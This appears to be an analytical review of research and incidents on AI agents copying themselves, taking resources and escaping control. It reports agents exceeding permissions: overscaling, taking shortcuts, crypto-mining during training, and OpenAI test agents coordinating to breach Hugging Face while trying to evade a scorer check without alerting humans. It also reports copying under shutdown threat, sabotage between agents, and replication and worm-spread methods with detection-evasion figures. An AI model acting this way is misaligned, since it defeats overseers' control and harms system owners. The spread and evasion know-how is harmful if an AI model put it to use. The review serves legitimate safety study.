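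Some of the excess was plainly error. An agent running on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, picked the wrong service, a program that Zhang and colleagues had planted as a distraction. It expanded that program to five copies and then to ten, which did not reduce the load. In another run, with written reasoning switched on, the same model went from one copy to two, found the load still high, and checked whether the new copy was working before adding more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning restrains copying, but it reduced the overshoots by only two trials in ten for each of the two Qwen3 models, which could easily be chance.

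They also say that agents in the test should remove surplus copies once the load falls, but the instruction does not ask for this, and they did not measure whether any agent did it. An agent that kept spare machines after the load fell would have been more interesting than one that briefly started too many.

### Copying under threat of shutdown

In the second test, an automated process kept removing copies of the service. The agent was warned that this might happen and told that its "primary mission is to ensure your core service remains continuously available". To succeed, it had to set up a separate group of at least three copies that the process would not remove. Zhang and colleagues call this an escape, but an agent that did it was also carrying out its mission. The copies stayed inside the cluster. For models such as Claude and GPT-4o, they contained only the agent software and its settings,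 and the model itself kept running on its developer's servers.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet never made too many copies under load, but it did so in seven of ten trials in this scenario. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that threatening a model's core objective can trigger aggressive replication. In one of their traces, however, the extra copies seem to have come from a mistake. The agent created a new group of three copies, detected that the old group was still shrinking, and created another three, apparently without taking into account that the first new group had solved the problem.

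The two tests are also hard to compare because both the task and the scoring changed. The aggregate count seems to include every new copy in the load test, but it cannot in the shutdown test, where Qwen-2.5-72B copied itself in eight trials and still has a count of zero. In one trace, this model repeatedly tried to restore the old group to nine copies, and the loop had no natural end only because the automated process kept removing them.

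Zhang and colleagues made two changes to the load test that allow a cleaner test of the threat. They first added a ban, telling the agent "you are not permitted to consume or interfere with any cluster resources". They then kept the ban and added that if the agent failed, "your service instance will be shut down and replaced by another agent". The table gives the number of trials with any copying, with the number that had too much copying in brackets.

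| Model | Original instruction | With the ban | With the ban and the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9 (6) | 2 (0) | 3 (2) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 (0) | 10 (0) | 10 (0) |
| Qwen3-32B, no written reasoning | 10 (10) | 9 (7) | 9 (7) |

The threat made little difference. Under threat, o4-mini copied in three trials instead of two, an increase that Zhang and colleagues emphasise. The ban had a large effect on two models and little or none on the others. Claude Sonnet 4 still copied in every trial despite the ban, although Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models stopped altogether. It never made more copies than the job required. Ignoring a ban to finish a job and then stopping is a safety problem, but it does not look like a desire to expand.

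### The Framework in Practice reports

The load test also appears in the July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Zhang and colleagues work. That edition attributes the copying to "autonomous intent", meaning an internal decision by the agent to replicate. But the experiment records which commands an agent issued, and the agent could add copies either because it wanted to spread or because it read the operations manual correctly.

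The February 2026 update, version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, summarises the load test and adds the shutdown test. In the shutdown test, the agent has to move its service elsewhere, whereas in the load test it could add copies in place. The results match those of Zhang and colleagues for the same 21 variants, so the update is not independent confirmation. It evaluates newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on other risks, but reports no replication results for them.

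The update's list of changes also describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's recovery rate as rising from 0 to 70 per cent under threat. Those figures match its overuse rate, whereas its completion rate on the load task fell from 100 to 70 per cent.

### Three explanations for taking too much

An agent that takes more resources than its task allows might have a lasting aim to expand. It might instead be so eager to finish the task that it treats a limit as an obstacle. Or it might be role-playing, because the prompt resembles a story in which an AI fights for survival.

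These explanations lead to different predictions. An agent with a lasting aim should take resources even when they do not help with its task, and keep taking them after the task is done. An over-eager agent should take extra resources when they are useful for the task, especially when it has no permitted way to finish. An agent that is role-playing should respond to dramatic cues, such as a threat of replacement, and take resources less often in ordinary settings.

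Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, varied several of these conditions separately. They gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, an agent could keep a cloud service running by taking another team's budget credits. In another, it could get a job onto accelerators before a deadline by using a higher-priority account it had not been assigned. Other shortcuts included disabling shutdown controls and leaving hidden notes for future sessions. The prompt stated the task but did not mention the shortcut.

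Each model did each task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in all. The baseline condition forbade the shortcut and left the official procedure open, and each of the others changed one or two things. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent.

| Change | Effect on the rate of shortcuts |
|---|---|
| Block the official procedure | Up 15.7 percentage points from the baseline |
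| Permit the shortcut | Up 6.2 points from the baseline |
| Make the rule vague | Up 4.8 points from the baseline |
| Say that success is critical | No change from the baseline |
| Also describe the stakes as existential | Down 0.5 points from critical stakes alone |
| Permit the shortcut but make it useless | Down 7.6 points from a useful, permitted shortcut |

Blocking the official procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37. This is consistent with over-eagerness, though most agents still did not take the shortcut. Dramatic language did not increase the number of shortcuts, which is evidence against role-play as the main cause in these tasks.

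The runs in which the shortcut was useless give the best evidence about whether agents have a lasting aim to acquire resources. Agents that had permission to take something did so in about 17 of 210 runs when it would help them, and in about one when it would not. An agent that valued resources for their own sake, or as a reserve for later goals, would have had a reason to take them in both cases. However, the tasks were short, and an agent that expected to lose everything at the end of a session would have little use for a reserve.

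The transcripts support this. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed that the agent took a shortcut to complete its task in 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those it had tried the official route first. In one run, GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, was 500 credits short and moved exactly 500 from another team, noting that the finance department could sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished.

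Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none in 168 runs each. In a follow-up that repeated the blocked condition on three tasks with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy cut the shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4. Giving the agents an approved way to report that they were stuck worked equally well. These results would be surprising if the shortcuts came from a settled desire for resources.

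### How much earlier tests depended on the prompt

People who claim that AI models will try to escape often cite the experiments in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), by Meinke and colleagues. Scheming here means secretly working against the people in charge. In tests of this kind, models disabled oversight, introduced subtle errors and tried to copy their own weights elsewhere. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues class the work as a test of capability in which the models were strongly nudged, so it is poor evidence of what the models would have done without the nudging.

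*SchemeArena* (2026) measured the effect of the prompt by comparing four models with and without an explicit long-term goal in their instructions. They schemed in 74 to 81 per cent of runs with the goal, and still did so in 22 to 32 per cent without it, even with no added pressure or instruction to scheme. The comparison cannot separate over-eagerness from role-play, because a stated goal both assigns a task and suggests what sort of character the AI is supposed to be. Two of the four models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind the current frontier.

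Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite two further results that suggest caution. Hopman and colleagues (2026) found low rates of self-preservation and resource acquisition in realistic settings, but the rates rose sharply when short passages in the prompt encouraged the model to act independently. Schlatter and colleagues (2025) reported that models often sabotaged their own shutdown while working on simple mathematics problems. Follow-up work by Rajamanoharan and Nanda indicated that ambiguous instructions explained much of this, since a model told to finish the problems could reasonably have been unsure whether shutdown took priority.

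### Copies of one model in conflict

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, posted by its Frontier Red Team on 13 August 2026, describes the clearest recent case of agents seizing control of a machine, in an experiment that involved no story about survival. Three copies of one Claude model ran on separate machines. Each had to rewrite the same program, on a fourth machine, in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model it tested, and says that behaviour it had seen in real deployments inspired the experiment. The post summarises the instructions without printing them, so outsiders cannot check whether the wording nudged the agents.

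All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Agents disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly killed rivals' processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating malware, which is much easier to spread than the model that wrote it.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or did not end. With the more capable Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, although the agents often locked out their rivals first. In several of these runs, the agents held a contest to see whose version of the program ran fastest, and the losers gave up their assignments.

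The sabotage is consistent with agents pursuing their assigned tasks too eagerly. Their instructions conflicted, and each agent fought for control of the machine its task depended on. Agents also removed their malicious code after many of the truces, which would be odd if they wanted control for its own sake.

In this conflict, copies with identical weights diverged because they had different tasks. But copies with the same task may cooperate well. In another Anthropic experiment, 45 agents with identical instructions shared a forum while they searched for software flaws, and they built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of search.

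### Whether any experiment found growth without a stopping point

None of these experiments found a model that pursued growth for its own sake. The closest case to runaway resource use came from another Anthropic test, in which agents had to submit jobs through a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Each agent was only trying to get its own jobs done, but because the agents ran on similar models, they all adopted the same bad tactic. A large population of agents could therefore overwhelm shared computers even if no agent sought more computing power than its tasks required.

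In the shutdown test, Gemini 2.5 Flash made the most copies overall, averaging nine per trial. The number varied widely between trials, and the model rarely managed to move its service to safety. This looks more like confusion than planning, but a confused agent with access to a large cluster could still do a lot of damage.

These experiments cannot rule out a lasting aim that appears only over longer periods or when a model believes nobody is testing it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found just 11 transcripts in which a model clearly recognised a test, though models may recognise tests without saying so. In ten of the 11, the model did not take the shortcut. One Gemini transcript includes the remark "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test."

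Small experiments can also miss rare behaviour. Zero shortcuts in 168 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8 per cent, if the runs are independent. A tendency to expand that appeared in one run in a thousand would probably not have appeared in a sample of that size. If a developer had 200,000 copies working and each carried out one task, it would appear about 200 times.

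## Experiments on whether AI models can copy themselves between machines

A tendency to expand, however rare, would matter only in a model that could act on it. Between 2024 and October 2026, researchers tested models by telling them to replicate. In the first tests, a model had to copy itself onto a machine it could already use. Later tests required it to break into the machine first, and the latest also required each new copy to attack the next machine.

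### Early tests

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, broke replication into 86 small tasks. The seven models that Black and colleagues tested did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's interface. They did worse at installing copies on new machines and keeping access to them. One task in this weaker area tested whether an agent could deploy copies of itself across a network and whether a copy could then do the same. Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time but were improving rapidly.

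Scores on separate tasks can make a model look more capable than it is. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families of tasks, but the measure gave credit if any one of ten attempts worked. A model that succeeded in only 7 per cent of attempts would reach 50 per cent. A full replication also requires every stage to work in the same run. If there were ten stages and each succeeded nine times in ten, all ten would succeed in only 35 per cent of runs. Black and colleagues say that success on every component would not guarantee that a model could replicate from start to finish.

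Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already tested the whole sequence in an easier setting, where the models had direct access to the target and did not have to get into somebody else's computer. They gave two open-weight models an agent harness, which is software that lets a model issue commands and see the results. Over ten trials, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a separate, working replica 50 per cent of the time and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B 90 per cent of the time, according to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*. When the agents ran into missing files or conflicting programs, they fixed the problem or restarted the system. In a second study, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave the smaller Qwen2.5-32B the same direct access, and it succeeded 70 per cent of the time.

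The UK institute's measure of replication ability rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, though the institute saw no model spontaneously try to copy itself in those evaluations. Over roughly the same period, developers gave replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from the relevant list of thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay releases. Much of the later evidence therefore comes from outside groups, or from company research that does not formally affect whether a model is released.

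### Breaking in before copying

In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by Palisade Research, combined hacking and copying in one test. Each run used two isolated environments on a server with accelerators. The agent ran in one, and the other hosted a website with a single planted weakness of a common type. The researchers told the agent to break in, find the login details, and install a working model with its harness on the target. A run counted as a success only if the new model answered requests.

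Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 47 runs and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 48. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36. The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves, because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their results show how well they can set up another developer's model on a hacked machine. An escaped AGI would need this skill, but only after it had obtained its own weights.

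The stages at which runs failed are more informative than the totals.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the target | Got the weights onto it | Working replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
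| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |

Casanova-Mazet, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said that "what is genuinely new is the trajectory", meaning the rise in Claude models' success rate from 6 to 81 per cent within a year. But the oldest of the three Claude models already took control of the target every time, so all the improvement came in the later steps of moving a very large set of files and getting the model to run. The trend therefore shows how quickly models have learned to install other models, but gives almost no evidence about whether they have become better at breaking into well-defended machines.

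Qwen3.5-122B failed most often when the agent that had broken in was supposed to hand the copying over to a second agent. Only 15 of the 30 runs that reached that point started the second agent. Palisade's researchers attribute most failures after the handover to transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of working memory. They had not tuned the software harness for any model, so a better harness might raise the success rate even if the models did not improve.

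These figures leave out refusals. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82, usually because the model treated the request as unauthorised access. If refusals count as failures, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 7 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 15 per cent. Leaving refusals out makes sense in a test of capability. They are also a weak barrier against a human attacker, who can describe the task as a hacking contest or retrain an open-weight model not to refuse. They could matter more for an AI that spread on its own initiative, because every exact copy would inherit the original's tendency to refuse.

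### Copies that make further copies

A population grows over several generations only if the copies can replicate too. Palisade's researchers tested this by saving each compromised machine exactly as the agent had left it and starting the next attack from there, against a site with a different weakness. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 10 of 114 runs at the second hop (from the first compromised machine to the next) and in 6 of 94, or 6 per cent, at the third. It refused in another 327 runs at the third hop. Counting those refusals, about 1.4 per cent of runs at that hop produced a replica.

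The success rate fell from 19 per cent at the first hop to 6 per cent at the third. The targets differed at each hop, and more runs failed during copying and set-up. The decline does not show that copies get worse, since the weights were identical and the replicas usually broke in without difficulty, taking full control in 90 of 94 runs at the third hop.

A separate demonstration used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first machine and then did not intervene. Each copy broke into the next machine, installed itself, passed on the original instruction and started its successor. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was ready to continue when the researchers ended the experiment.

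The chain took about 54 minutes per hop, and the number of machines rose linearly from one to four because each copy had only one target. If every copy had kept attacking new targets at that pace and every attack had succeeded, the number of copies would have doubled every 54 minutes and passed 100 million within about a day. But there are far fewer suitable machines than that, and the researchers supplied the targets in this experiment.

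Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, came closer to creating a spreading population. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines to resemble a company's servers, workstations and connected devices, and released one agent into it. The agent had no map of the network and no list of its weaknesses. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4 of them. The longest chain of copies in each run averaged 5.1 generations, and the longest in any run was seven.

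Guan and colleagues say that the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent. They seem to have divided the number of exploited machines by the 31.3 weaknesses that the worm correctly identified. Their figure of 61.8 per cent for the share of machines with a copy is correct.

The number of copies grew from one to about 21 in a week, doubling every day and a half on average. Growth was probably faster early on, because targets became scarcer as the worm spread. If each generation was larger than the last by a constant factor, each copy would have had to produce about 1.5 new ones on average to reach the observed total in five generations. That is above the threshold of 1, but only in a network where every machine had at least one weakness that the worm could exploit.

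The network had no active defences, so the worm's spread was limited only by the size of the network, the seven-day length of each run and the worm's own failures. It never took control of about ten of the machines, and on nearly three others it gained control but failed to install a copy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the worm's success rate at about 80 per cent for finding a weakness and about 53 per cent for the next stage. Guan and colleagues call the individual agents fragile, but the worm as a whole did better than they did because other copies could return to a target after one had failed.

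Copies also shared stolen passwords and divided targets among themselves, which is the kind of pooling that Crawley and Tanaka model. The worm used public security notices to exploit three weaknesses that became known only after its language model had been trained. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploit stops it, but patching one flaw would close only one of this worm's routes.

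The 20.4 machines could not all run the language model, however, because it needed a data-centre accelerator. Copies on machines without one had to use a machine that had one for their reasoning. At the start of each run, that machine was outside the network and stood in for an earlier victim. A compromised thermostat would extend the worm's reach but not its capacity to run the model. Much of the reasoning also depended on an elaborate harness, which Guan and colleagues had designed to supply the technical knowledge and memory that a small model lacks.

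### Cheap household devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study of whether a worm could operate without any data-centre hardware. Zhou and Freeman consider a small model that spreads among devices such as smart ovens and unbranded television boxes, and would have no central point that anybody could switch off. They tested parts of this process separately, and these parts do not yet make a complete, working worm.

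Zhou and Freeman found that a model with 9 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, could get inference running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, these ranged from a small hobbyist computer to Apple machines, a gaming PC and Google's AI chips. The result shows that a small model can adapt to unfamiliar equipment, but it is weaker evidence about household gadgets, since several of these machines are far more powerful than a television box.

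Notes that the model left for its successors also raised the success rate for setting up inference from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent, according to *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on the study from volny.centrum.cz. A population of copies could therefore become better at spreading without any change to its weights, though somebody who seized one device might be able to read the notes.

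In another test, Anthropic's researchers bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each and connected them to run one model together. Each box had between 1 and 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to run Google's Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters alone, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a word or a piece of one. At that speed, a passage of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes, and an agent that has to read error messages and try again may need many such passages.

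The most complete test used eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Tom's Hardware points out that GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller and older model, rather than copying itself. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because the simulated devices could not hold it. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

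Measured by installations, GLM-5.2 spread to eight devices. But if the small models it installed could not repeat the process, their own reproduction number was zero, and shutting down the one server that ran GLM-5.2 would have stopped the spread. The worm that Zhou and Freeman warn about would not depend on a single server.

They had also left the devices' debugging port open without a password. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that they therefore call the results an upper bound and quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Saxton then tried a model with 1 billion parameters on the small computer that controls his home. He gave it a list of three devices it could control, and it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. His one-evening test of a much smaller model proves little about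 Anthropic's forecast, but it illustrates the kind of mistake that ruins a long sequence of steps.

The set-up times make Zhou and Freeman's projected doubling time of days plausible. The Czech report gives 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model to prepare inference and 71 to 150 hours for the larger one. Suppose each device makes one attempt after another with the smaller model, set-up takes up all the time, and no device is lost. The population would then double every 28 to 51 hours if every attempt succeeded, or every two to four days if 45 per cent did. Searching for new targets or losing devices to removal would slow growth further. Anthropic estimates that even a fleet the size of one large past botnet would have no more computing power than about 40 Nvidia H100 chips.

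Zhou and Freeman's forecast for the end of 2026 is narrower than some headlines. They say that small models will match GLM-5.2's capability by then if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators "may be possible soon after". The forecast was still unresolved when Saxton wrote on 22 October, more than two months before the deadline. A small model that reaches that level will be able to pass a simplified test on devices with an open port, but it would still have to get into real devices and run fast enough on them to be useful. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that Anthropic did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres, where the hardware for a capable model is.

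### Weak targets and conspicuous transfers

All the recent tests made breaking in easier than usual. Each of Palisade's targets had one simple weakness and none of the usual protections, such as a website firewall or intrusion-detection software. Each site also stored login details for the whole machine, which real websites rarely do, and the instructions named the target. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* acknowledges all of this and says that the main obstacle outside a laboratory is probably finding reachable servers with suitable accelerators and an exploitable weakness. Palisade did not test whether models could find such servers.

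Palisade's researchers reply that AI hacking is advancing separately and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. That is a fair description of the experiment, but it means the headline success rates cannot be applied to ordinary servers. Guan and colleagues similarly defend their test by saying that each weakness in their network was realistic but the number of weaknesses was artificial, because a real network mixes vulnerable machines with well-protected ones. Their worm had to scan the network for targets, which makes the test harder than Palisade's in one respect, but it never had to search through thousands of secure machines to find a vulnerable one.

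Copying a model is also hard to hide. The files for Qwen3.5-122B come to about 119 gigabytes, far more than ordinary malware. A defender could look for the transfer, for unusual activity on the accelerators or for a new program serving a model. Palisade's researchers accept that detection is possible in principle but say it may fail, because the agents used several methods of transfer and companies that work with AI routinely move large models. Some agents, without being prompted, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of copying them from the previous machine. On many company networks, such a download would look like normal work.

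That reply works best where large models are common, which is also where the suitable accelerators are. It works less well for household gadgets, because it is odd for a television box to suddenly receive several gigabytes and start exchanging data with its neighbours. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic sees a trade-off that favours defenders, because a worm must spread more slowly to stay hidden. Few households watch their network traffic, however, so an internet provider might have to detect the worm.

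Guan and colleagues left out features that would have helped their worm hide, partly to avoid giving criminals a useful tool, so a malicious version would be harder to detect than the one they tested. But nobody on their network was trying to detect it. These two simplifications bias the results in opposite directions, and the experiment can't show which bias is larger.

### How many attempts a copy needs

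Both problems affect the reproduction number. Weak targets inflate the chance of success, and conspicuous transfers reduce the number of attempts before removal. Palisade's results for models that copied their own weights give the following break-even points.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts a copy needs to replace itself |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, first hop | 33% | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, first hop | 19% | about 5 |
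| Qwen3.5-122B, second hop | 9% | about 11 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third hop | 6% | about 17 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third hop, refusals counted as failures | 1.4% | about 70 |

Claude Opus 4.6's 81 per cent does not belong in the table, because its replicas were Qwen models and would have spread at Qwen's rate.

Palisade's researchers say that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. If failed attempts take equally long, a copy with a 6 per cent success rate would take an average of 8.5 to 17 hours to produce one successor. The researchers compare the speed of spread with the security firm Mandiant's finding that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. A copy that lasted that long could make 240 to 480 attempts and leave an average of 14 to 29 successors. An automatic system that removed copies within eight hours would limit each copy to 16 attempts, and the population would shrink.

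That calculation favours the worm by assuming hundreds of targets as weak as Palisade's for every copy. If only one in a hundred of the machines it attacked had both the right hardware and a usable weakness, the success rate would fall to 0.06 per cent, and making one copy would take about 1,700 attempts, or five to ten weeks at the same pace. A well-designed agent would take less time, because it could quickly rule out most unsuitable machines instead of spending half an hour on each. How much time it would save depends on the search for suitable machines, which Palisade left out.

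On household devices, each attempt would take 28 to 51 hours, so 17 attempts would take 20 to 36 days. That is slow for malware, but the owner of a cheap television box may never check what is running on it, and a copy that survives for a year has time for well over a hundred attempts.

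## Incidents in which AI agents used outside computers without permission

The copying tests measured what models could do when instructed, against targets that researchers had weakened. AI developers have also reported cases in which agents went beyond their tasks on real systems without being told to. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe three such cases in enough detail to examine what the agents took, whether they copied themselves or gained computing power, what stopped them, and why they did it.

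### Cryptocurrency mining during training

The closest case to an AI agent taking computing power without being asked to happened during the training of ROME, a model for programming and other multi-step computer work. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital money by doing large amounts of arithmetic. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred over several runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, it found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running tools and code.

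ROME was being trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. None of its tasks included mining or required it. In one episode, the agent also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. This kind of connection bypasses checks on incoming traffic and lets someone at the other end control the machine.

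The agent mined cryptocurrency on accelerators that the team had assigned to training, so it diverted computing power without adding any. *Let It Flow* does not report that the agent copied itself. Mining uses computing power to make money, which would help an agent grow only if it spent the money on more machines. The team does not report how long the mining lasted, how much it earned, or where any proceeds went, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agent had a use for the money or had merely run a familiar kind of program.

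The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training. "Instrumental" suggests a means to some end, but the team names no end that mining would have served. Over-eagerness, which explained most of the shortcuts in the office-task experiments, is a poor explanation here, because the mining took capacity away from training and did not help with the agent's task. A habit that the model picked up by accident is a somewhat better explanation. The team did not publish the agent's written reasoning from those episodes, which might show which explanation is right, or say how individual episodes ended. To address the behaviour, it trained the model on examples in which an agent meets a similar temptation and stays within bounds.

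### How 1,200 agents found one another

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the public library of models. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research investigated separately. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning.

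The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. Of its 898 tasks, 198 remain unsolved by any model, and some of those are probably impossible. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability, and had meant to isolate every agent from the internet and from the other agents.

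OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. Many of those with hopeless tasks looked for a way to cheat and discovered they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. Late on 8 July one agent opened what became the main message board. After three hours 53 agents were posting on it, and after six hours 76 were. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

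None of the agents had reproduced (their reproduction number was zero), although on a graph this might look like a population of AIs multiplying. OpenAI's own test runs had started them. The board grew because agents that were already running came across it and recruited one another, and because OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. Growth of this kind cannot exceed the number of agents that the developer starts.

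### What the agents took

The agents found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. They then uploaded files that made Hugging Face's servers return confidential data and, later, run the agents' commands. OpenAI counts 41 compromised "workers", the environments in which Hugging Face processes datasets. The agents also gained administrator-level access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. Outside Hugging Face, they broke into a rented environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and stored files in a stranger's account on another service.

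The agents used outside computers to fetch data, relay traffic and pass on commands, while the models themselves kept running for OpenAI's tests. Neither investigation reports that an agent copied a model's weights to another machine, although hundreds of agents had joined an attack on a company that stores model weights, and some could start programs on its clusters. The absence of any such report is modest evidence against a general tendency to replicate. It would be stronger if the machines were known to have suitable accelerators.

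The agents did not always protect their own runs either. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash them or make them fail their task, because the results would help others to cheat. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Bostrom's point that a particular instance may matter little to software with duplicates explains only part of this, because many of the agents that benefited had different tasks. Several volunteers had also concluded that they had almost no chance of succeeding themselves, so they had little to lose.

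The agents' notes, keys and code outlasted the agents themselves. One agent passed its notes to a newly launched agent that had the same task and a larger budget. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package store. To remove a population like this, defenders would have to stop the running copies and also find the material they had left behind.

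### What ended the attack

The attack lost most of its force at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that the investigators' analysis ranked as the main coordinators were gone by early that day. Nobody has explained why, but Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process killed them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, two days after they first ran commands on its servers.

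OpenAI took longer, noticing suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and linking it to Hugging Face the next day, 12 days after its agents had reached the internet. That is close to the ten-day median for detecting intrusions that Palisade's researchers used to estimate how far a self-copying model could spread. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out that there had been earlier chances to act. On 27 June, for instance, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already using the package store to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

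### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer, or get access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
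| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the target software | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, the program that marks the test, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. On either account, the agents were trying to pass their test, and Hugging Face reached a similar view. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

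The agents had already worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They held off submitting it because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without using the specified flaw. Much of the attack was an attempt to get around this check, which OpenAI did not run.

The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials are the strongest evidence in these cases for instrumental convergence. Agents with many different tasks came to value the same general-purpose means, and some reasoned that new capabilities would help the whole group even if they did nothing for their own task. But there were signs of a limit. One leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's machines were connected to the test, and seemed to lose interest when the agents it had assigned found no connection. Its run ended soon afterwards, so the change of mind is uncertain,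 but it is consistent with the experiments in which agents rarely took resources that would not help them.

More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active on the board before the attack took part in it, though many recognised that doing so was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one other agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

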